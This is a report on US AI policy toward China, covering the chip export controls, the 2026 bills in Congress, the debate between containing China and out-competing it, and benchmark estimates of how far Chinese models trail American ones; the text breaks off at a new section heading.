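# Containing China or Out-Competing It: The Debate over US AI Strategy since 2025

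## AI chips and the American controls on them

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2022 American governments have treated the gap between them as a matter of national security. Washington can try to stay ahead by limiting China's access to technology, chiefly the specialised chips that run AI and the machines that make them. It can also try to advance faster by building data centres, attracting researchers and selling American systems around the world. Nearly everyone in the debate wants some of both, but they disagree about which to emphasise and what to do when one policy harms the other, as when a ban on selling a chip to China costs the American company that designed it revenue.

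Most of that debate is about hardware, and it is hard to follow without knowing what an AI chip does, who can make one, and which sales American law already restricts.

### Training, inference and compute

The AI models at issue consist of very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Developers find good values for them through training. In its basic form, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of fragments. Running the finished model, which is called inference, doesn't change the parameters. The computer takes a question and produces an answer one fragment at a time. Both training and inference require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, many of which a suitable processor can do at once. The processing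 power needed for this is called compute.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can in theory perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand H100s would finish the work in about two and a half weeks, while a thousand would need nearly six months. Frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, need far more computation, and their developers also run many smaller experiments before the main training run.

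A single answer takes very little computation by comparison, but a popular model produces answers all day for millions of users. Inference has also become part of training, because developers now have a model attempt the same problem many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Inference strains a different part of the chip, the memory, because the processor has to read through the parameters stored there to produce each fragment of an answer. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, as the H100's does, the chip can make at most 48 such passes a second, however fast it multiplies. Operators can ease this limit by handling many users' requests in each pass, but they cannot remove it, which is why memory matters so much in what follows.

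### Who makes the chips

An AI chip combines a central logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Each stack consists of layers of memory silicon wired together so that data can move in and out very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory on a common base with thousands of fine connections. A manufacturer that lacks any one of these cannot ship finished chips.

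The supply chain for American AI chips spans several countries. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and AMD is its main American rival in the open market. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the logic dies and does much of the packaging. The HBM comes mainly from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, with a smaller share from the American firm Micron. The factories depend on toolmakers, of which the Dutch company ASML is the hardest to replace. Its lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to be exported to China. ASML also makes the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan.

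China has counterparts to most of these firms, but they are some years behind. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, SMIC fabricates them, and CXMT is the country's main hope for HBM. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on DUV equipment, which adds steps and produces more defective chips. Making enough chips is therefore as much of a problem as designing them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026), an analysis for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, emphasizes that Chinese plants cannot produce as many advanced chips as the country's AI companies want.

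To compare supplies of such different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing power on paper. The US Commerce Department's own yardstick serves for the conversion. It multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and calls the result total processing performance. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, does 148 trillion and scores about 2,370. One H20 is thus 0.15 H100e, and a shipment of 100,000 comes to 15,000 H100e. Nvidia's published specifications give these values for the chips that recur most often in the debate:

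| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.35 |
| H20 (2024) | 2,370 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| H200 (2024) | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| B200, of the Blackwell generation (2024) | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

H100-equivalents do not account for memory speed. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, but its memory is faster, so it is much more useful for inference than that figure suggests. The H200 counts as one H100 although its memory is over 40 per cent faster. The unit also leaves out software and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter when thousands of chips work on one job.

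### The controls from 2022 to 2025

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology to particular countries or buyers, or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the controls on AI chips under powers that Congress has delegated. It can therefore tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress, and it has done both since 2022.

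The first broad rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The bureau would normally refuse the licence. The A100 and the H100 met both conditions. The rule also cut off Chinese plants making advanced logic and memory chips from American tools and the help of American engineers. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own tool controls in 2023.

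Nvidia quickly offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 cut down in much the same way. Both were legal to sell and, for many purposes, nearly as good as the originals. In October 2023 the bureau brought them under the controls by dropping the test of link speed, so that processing power alone could trigger the licence requirement. It also added a measure of performance density (the processing score divided by the area of the die) to catch smaller chips that buyers might combine. Nvidia then brought out the H20, whose processing score of about 2,370 is just below one of the new thresholds, which began at 2,400. Because the limits are numerical, chip designers know exactly what they can still sell, and the bills now before Congress contain a clause aimed at the practice of designing chips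 to fall just below the limits.

In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to HBM itself, which Chinese companies had been buying from abroad to put beside their own logic dies.

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. Earlier rules had covered China and a few dozen other countries, but this one required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy more or less freely. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy at all. Most of the rest faced a ceiling of 790 million points of processing performance per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100e, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The rule was meant partly to stop China from using third countries to get chips it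 could not buy directly, and partly to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied states.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. Opponents of controls still see this as correcting a mistake. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, lists the rescission among the ways President Trump has made it easier for allies to buy American.

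In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would allow them again. Khawam sees the reversal as a break with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable. In this reading, the administration had begun to use chip restrictions as a tool of trade policy.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, combined the strategies of denial and promotion. For denial, it called for new controls on the components of chipmaking tools, pressure on allies to adopt matching rules, and stricter enforcement of the chip controls, including a study of features that would verify a chip's location. For promotion, it called for exporting the American AI stack, a package of US chips, cloud services, models and applications. The two strategies are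 easily compatible when the chips go to allies, but the plan set no performance limit on the chips China could buy. The administration later loosened its controls on sales to China. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered such sales case by case.

### The four bills before Congress

At the start of December 2026, the controls still consisted of Commerce Department rules, which a president could change without Congress. The rules still barred sales of Blackwell chips to China but allowed H200 sales under licence. The controls on tools and HBM remained in force, and a rule of November 2026 had begun to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Four bills would write some of these controls into statute or add new ones.

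The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by the Republican Jim Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four colleagues, sets export rules for two classes of data-centre chips. "Covered" chips begin at a processing score of 4,800, or lower if they are dense enough or their memory is fast enough. The H200 is covered. The H20 seems to be covered too, because although its processing score falls short of every threshold in the bill, its memory bandwidth is almost three times the 1,400 gigabytes a second needed to qualify. Before licensing a covered chip for China, the Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice and certify, among other things, that the buyer does not support the Chinese military and that the sale would not reduce America's advantage in installed processing power. "Restricted" chips, which include Blackwell, begin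 at a score of 21,000, and the department would have to refuse every licence for them. To catch chips designed to fit under a limit, the restricted class also includes any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches the ordinary processing thresholds, even if it is weaker than an H200.

The refusal is the stronger of the two measures. The 30-day notice copies the procedure for foreign arms sales, in which Congress can stop a sale by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s and that none has blocked a sale. Notice does make a sale public, though, and in arms exports the real bargaining takes place before the formal notice.

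It is unclear how long the ban on the best chips would last. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a July summary from the sponsor, presents the bill as confirming President Trump's existing prohibition for 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised version that circulated in November as a permanent ban. The latest account, a Bloomberg report published in The Business Times as *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, gives a term of at least 18 months.

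To combat smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad come with a way to track their location or monitor inventories, so that exporters and officials could notice when a shipment had been diverted. Supporters quoted by the House Foreign Affairs Committee say it would carry out the Action Plan's recommendation on location checks. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government only $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Feasibility is a bigger concern. Nvidia, which would have to build the mechanism into its products, joined other chip companies in calling it untested and possibly infeasible. That objection has been somewhat weaker since 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips,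 to install software that can report where its processors are.

The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to the machines that make chips. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for an advocacy group that supports all three of these bills, argues that a ban on selling China finished chips loses its point if China can buy the tools to make its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill as introduced in April 2026 would ban the export of DUV lithography machines to anywhere in China and name five Chinese semiconductor companies in the statute as restricted buyers. Most such machines are Dutch or Japanese, so much depends on other governments. FDD Action's endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), explains that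 allies would have 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over every allied chipmaking tool built with American technology. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets. An earlier draft would have banned toolmakers from maintaining restricted machines already in China, but negotiators have since changed the bill to allow this work with American permission.

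The Remote Access Security Act addresses a gap in export controls. The older controls apply to the movement of goods, so they do little to restrict a Chinese company that rents time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. The act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of controlled hardware where that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House of Representatives has passed the act. It is not among the bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to this year's defence legislation. Part of its purpose may still survive, because the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes provisions against Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The White House added them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export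 controls in defense bill*, though as of November it had endorsed none of the bills.

The other three bills would become law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets American military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often try to get their bills into it. Lawmakers have used it for export controls before, in 1998, when they reclassified commercial satellites as munitions to keep rocket technology from China. The former congressman writing in Townhall voted for that change but now offers it as a warning, because foreign firms responded by building satellites without American parts. A bill added to the NDAA can also be dropped before the act passes. A year ago, Nvidia and the White House got the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip bill, removed from the final text.

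This time the bills have come further. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to a wider package, and on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent they needed. People who described the talks to Bloomberg said the bills had changed very little. The package still faces disputes unrelated to chips. For instance, twelve senators want to remove its provisions on defence cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. As of 5 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final text, neither chamber had voted on it, and none of the four bills was law. Any bill still unfinished when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to become Speaker of the House that day, supports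 the chip provisions.

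## What containing and out-competing mean, and who favours which

All four bills would work mainly by limiting what China can obtain. None would fund laboratories or connect data centres to the grid, which some participants in the debate would rather Congress focus on.

### The two strategies

Containment, a Cold War term applied here only to technology, means policy intended to keep China's AI capability below what it would otherwise be. It can therefore work even while Chinese models keep improving. FDD (2025), the think tank whose advocacy arm endorsed the MATCH Act, says export controls are meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" Chinese progress at the frontier, not to end it.

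Out-competing is policy meant to raise America's own AI capability, use and market share, whatever China does. Examples include research grants, faster permits for power lines and visas for foreign engineers. Most of these would still benefit Americans if China had no AI industry, whereas a ban on selling chips to China would have no purpose.

Nvidia's position fits neither definition well. It wants to sell chips to China so that Chinese developers keep building with American technology. That would increase American sales, as out-competing does, but it would also immediately give China more compute. The United States comes out ahead only if Chinese firms stay dependent, or if the revenue does more for American capability than the chips do for China's. Other writers deny that the two countries are in a race, and judge policies first by their effects on safety and prosperity.

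### What a wider lead can cost

Suppose that without any new policy the United States would reach some AI capability in January 2028 and China would reach it that September. Suppose also that restricting chip sales delays China by six months, because its developers have less compute, and delays the United States by one month, because American chip designers lose revenue and cut research. The US lead grows by five months, but Americans get the capability a month late, and the same goes for every later capability the policy affects.

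Two alternatives, with invented figures, make the choice clearer. A building programme might bring the American date forward by two months without changing China's. Selling chips to China might bring the American date forward by one month, through extra revenue, and the Chinese date forward by three.

| Policy | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | January 2028 | September 2028 | 8 months |
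| Restriction | February 2028 | March 2029 | 13 months |
| Building programme | November 2027 | September 2028 | 10 months |
| Chip sales to China | December 2027 | June 2028 | 6 months |

A military planner who cares only about relative power will rank the restriction first, the building programme second and chip sales last. A patient waiting for a drug that the new AI could help discover cares only about when the United States gets that AI, and will rank the building programme first, chip sales second and the restriction last. Anyone who also counts the benefits to Chinese patients has a further reason to dislike the restriction, which makes those patients wait six months longer.

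Most people care about both the size of the lead and how soon the United States arrives, so they have to decide how much of one they would give up for the other. The restriction beats doing nothing if five extra months of lead are worth a month's delay. Compared with the building programme, the restriction adds three months of lead but makes the United States three months later. Preferring it therefore takes a much stronger concern with relative power, since a month of lead would have to be worth more than a month of earlier arrival. The basic case for doing both is that, if the effects simply add up, the United States arrives in December 2027 with a lead of 15 months, which is earlier and further ahead than with no policy.

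Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, argues in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) that America shouldn't judge its success only by comparison with China. If it pulls ahead of China on some measure but doesn't make its own people safer or better off, he writes, it has failed.

Real participants disagree about the numbers as well as the values. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that restrictions push China to build up its own chip industry. If so, the six-month delay would shrink over time and might become a gain for China. Participants also disagree about what to measure. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, measures success by market share. By that standard, a ban on sales is a loss from the first day. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee,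 David Feith (2026) objects that share of the Chinese chip market is the wrong measure, because more American chips could help Chinese cloud and model companies take customers from American ones elsewhere.

### Policies that are hard to classify

To classify a policy as containing China or out-competing it, it is more useful to ask whose capability the policy directly changes than what motivated it, since the sponsors of almost any American AI policy mention China.

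Tracking exported chips is containment by this test, because a location check makes a chip harder to divert to China without making any American model better. Tracking might help American sales indirectly, since an official who can confirm that a shipment is still in Malaysia has less reason to refuse the next licence. That benefit depends on a cheap and reliable tracker. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the underlying dilemma as how to prevent misuse abroad without damaging the industry that the American lead depends on.

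The line is harder to draw with distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. Stopping Chinese companies from doing this to American models limits what they can build, so it is containment. It also protects American developers from competing with cheap imitations, which would reduce the income that pays for their next models. Feith, who calls the practice mass theft, supports a bill under which the government would identify the foreign companies involved and warn the models' owners.

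According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, the White House has reportedly proposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A ban would leave China's capability unchanged and raise American companies' share of their home market, but it would deprive American users of a cheap product. Out-competing is supposed to increase both market share and use, and here the two goals conflict.

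Giving American buyers priority for chips, as the failed GAIN AI Act would have done, can serve both strategies, depending on supply. When chips are scarce, each one that goes to an American buyer instead of a Chinese one adds to American compute and takes the same amount from China's. When chips are plentiful, American buyers gain nothing and the rule only adds a step to sales to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 at which Huang said that the best chips should go to US companies. Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against that.

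Exporting AI to third countries counts as out-competing, even when the aim is to keep Huawei out. The American seller wins the customer with a better or cheaper offer, and China loses business but not access to technology. Mark Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, writes that a country with a technological advantage can either restrict the technology or, by exporting it, spread it so widely that others come to rely on it. But a Chinese company may rent the exported chips, in which case the sale strengthens China too.

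### Who favours strict controls

Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argues that compute will probably decide the contest and that the United States should protect its lead in both the amount and quality of compute. One estimate behind this argument comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects Huawei to produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That would leave Chinese developers few substitutes for American chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the chip controls are working and that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, when the government introduced the main controls, and so is partly defending a former employer's record.

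In *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), writers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) say the controls slow China but do not stop it. They doubt that selling chips will keep China buying from American suppliers, because its government has spent decades trying to replace those suppliers.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the most prominent company on this side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that chip sales would boost China's own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because it sells access to closed models and Chinese developers with less compute would be weaker competitors.

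### Who puts growth or sales first

In *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS calls export controls a defensive tool and argues that the United States will win by teaching more of its people to build and use AI. Jensen also sees cuts to science funding as a threat to American competitiveness. Elly Rostoum of CEPA wants the United States to "out-build" China in talent, compute and infrastructure, because restrictions gain it only a few years. Rostoum also counts Huawei's limited capacity to make advanced chips as an American advantage. Controls on chipmaking tools are one reason that capacity is limited, so the building strategy depends partly on restrictions that Rostoum thinks have reached their limits.

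The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with technology companies among its funders, is more concerned with sales. It argues that American chip firms pay for research out of revenue, some of it from China, and it has modelled what losing the Chinese revenue would cost.

Nvidia has the most direct interest in selling to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated China's AI market at $50 billion. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, though the company has told investors to expect nothing from China. Huang accepts some limits for national security but says a complete ban would protect Huawei from competition. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, also accepts controls on the most advanced chips but wants to spread American technology abroad.

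Nvidia's credibility in Congress has fallen sharply. In November 2026 Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of an Nvidia customer already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that he resigned, then returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the board. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, notes that none of this refutes Huang's argument about Huawei.

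An author's employer is not a reliable guide to the author's view. Jensen at CSIS plays down controls, but Gregory Allen, a former CSIS adviser who now runs his own research firm, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that Nvidia chips had reached Chinese military AI researchers and that the company's safeguards were embarrassing. CNAS published the commentary *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* in 2024. A CFR podcast episode with McGuire as the guest has "Chip Bans Aren't Working" in its title.

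### Sullivan's deliberate mix

Sullivan's plan has two tracks, promoting American technology and protecting it. To promote it, the government would raise research funding to the highs of the 1960s, make it easier for foreign engineers to come and stay, and help factories adopt AI and robots. It would also offer financing to countries that might otherwise buy subsidised Chinese systems. To protect it, Sullivan favours a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few sensitive technologies, such as advanced chips, and ordinary trade in other goods, such as farm products and household goods.

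When promotion and protection conflict over chips, Sullivan chooses protection. He thinks loosening the controls would give up a decisive advantage. He also argues that the controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing had already made it a top priority. The timing does show that China would have sought self-sufficiency anyway, but not how much harder it tried once the controls began.

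The plan also depends on keeping the restrictions narrow. In his Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that they have already grown from a limited security measure to cover chips, memory, lithography, design software, chemicals and AI models.

How much protection makes sense may depend on how fast AI improves. Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is achievable and China is racing towards it, the United States should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* considers the opposite case, in which looser controls could be sensible.

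### Objections to the idea of a race

Writers who reject the race framing disagree with one another about chips. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the contest has no single finish line. The two countries compete over models, computing infrastructure, influence on the technology other countries use, and AI in machines such as robots and weapons, and a lead in one area doesn't guarantee a lead in another. Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with America ahead in the most advanced services and China spreading cheaper systems and putting AI into factories. He still warns against selling China the H200 chip, because the extra compute could help Chinese companies do both.

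Graylin would limit the controls to real military threats and weapons of mass destruction. The essay mainly argues against the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) will gain a lasting advantage. Graylin notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and that software is harder to guard than nuclear material. But Graylin concedes that controls could provide valuable time in a direct conflict, so even a temporary lead might matter.

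Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In this account, America is chasing the stag of permanent dominance by itself, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. One weakness of the comparison is that two rivals cannot share dominance over each other the way hunters can share a stag. The game better describes the cooperation on AI safety that Graylin recommends.

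On a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), guests Kyle Chan and David Edelman also found the framing too simple. Chan nevertheless said export controls were slowing Chinese developers for now, while giving China a reason to become self-reliant later. Edelman said Americans often use the race to justify policies they want for other reasons. Graylin suspects that AI companies and their investors do this to win lighter regulation and more public money. But companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies, with Anthropic opposing chip sales to China and Nvidia supporting them.

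## How large the American lead is

Nearly everyone in this debate assumes the United States is ahead, but the size of the lead depends on what they compare. In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from a few weeks to about eight months. The lead in installed computing power is much larger, roughly seven to one.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 30 competition mathematics problems. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because most models fail a hard new one and a year or two later the best models all score close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

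Epoch assumes that each model has one underlying capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the real ones. Models from 2023 and 2026 can be compared without being run on the same tests, because results from other models link them. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

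Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, with the maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4. Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score so far and finding the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. American models had passed that level on 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which scored 146.8. The lag was therefore eight and a half months.

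The gap seemed to narrow in early 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. But Epoch also cited evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks, which would make the true gap wider.

The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tries to limit that problem by including tests that developers cannot easily prepare for. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Its statistical method resembles Epoch's, but it ran the models itself and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made V4 look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's, it was closer to GPT-5,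 which was eight months old. Four of the tests show how much the choice matters:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics, public) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly secret) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, secret) | 44% | 78% |

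CAISI has a stake in the question because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, but its results are close to other estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months. Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

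### How a 2.7 per cent gap can mean several months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to show that the American lead is small. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by only 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and pick the better one. As with chess ratings, only the difference in points between two scores is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing anyone's preference. Claude had 1,503 points, so its lead was about 40 points, which implies that users would prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time.

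Those 40 points equal between five and six months of American progress at the recent pace. In February 2025 the American model in Stanford's comparison, OpenAI's o1, had about 1,406 points, and the American score rose by some 97 points over the next 13 months. China's DeepSeek-R1 had trailed o1 by just 0.4 per cent, so the American lead on this measure grew over the year.

Tests that report the share of correct answers can also hide a lag because scores rise more slowly as they approach 100 per cent. On a test that has become easy, a model that is months behind looks almost level with the leader. In Epoch's formula, a model that improves from 150 to 155 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 raises its score from 50 to 73 per cent. Improving from 165 to 170 raises the score only from 95 to 98 per cent, though the gain in capability is the same.

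### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Arena's test of building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

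Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the selection favoured certain skills. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task in many steps. None tested cybersecurity or work with very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test.

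Outside tests produced different estimates of the American lead. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By scaling01's calculation, American models had reached the same level on that index only 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. Over half the index's weight goes to agentic tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 was strong. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark that Epoch runs, K3 scored below an American model released seven months earlier.

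The blogger scaling01 used Epoch's first results and some of Moonshot's to make a preliminary estimate of K3's score on Epoch's index. The estimate was 155.5, which put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Its 90 per cent confidence range ran from 153.9 to 158.2, a difference equal to nearly four months of progress at the American frontier.

K3 did worst on cyber capabilities, a subject Moonshot had left out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker wanted, while K3 turned none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The evaluators had turned off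 the American models' outer safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked some of this work.

Axios and Fedasiuk were right that K3 had reached the frontier in some commercially useful skills. The broader claim that China had caught up doesn't hold, because American models still led on harder tests and on subjects that Moonshot hadn't selected.

### Comparisons since July

American companies have released stronger models since then. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently revised the index, so that 47 is not comparable with the 57 that K3 received in July. The same article cites an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude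 Opus 5.5. That is probably the best single estimate of the current gap in general capability, since it uses a recent American model and agrees with most earlier estimates.

Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, gave a smaller figure in October, when he calculated that the gap had fallen to 3 per cent from 15 per cent earlier in the year. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Lea compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

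A version of the same DeepSeek model did far worse on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a new test of professional tax work. An attempt must satisfy 95 per cent of the marking criteria to pass. The DeepSeek model passed 1.2 per cent of the time, against 10.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Kimi K3 never passed. The best Chinese result, 1.6 per cent, still beat one of Google's smaller models. Surge sells training data to AI developers, so its customers may have an advantage on its tests.

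### Models that companies have not released

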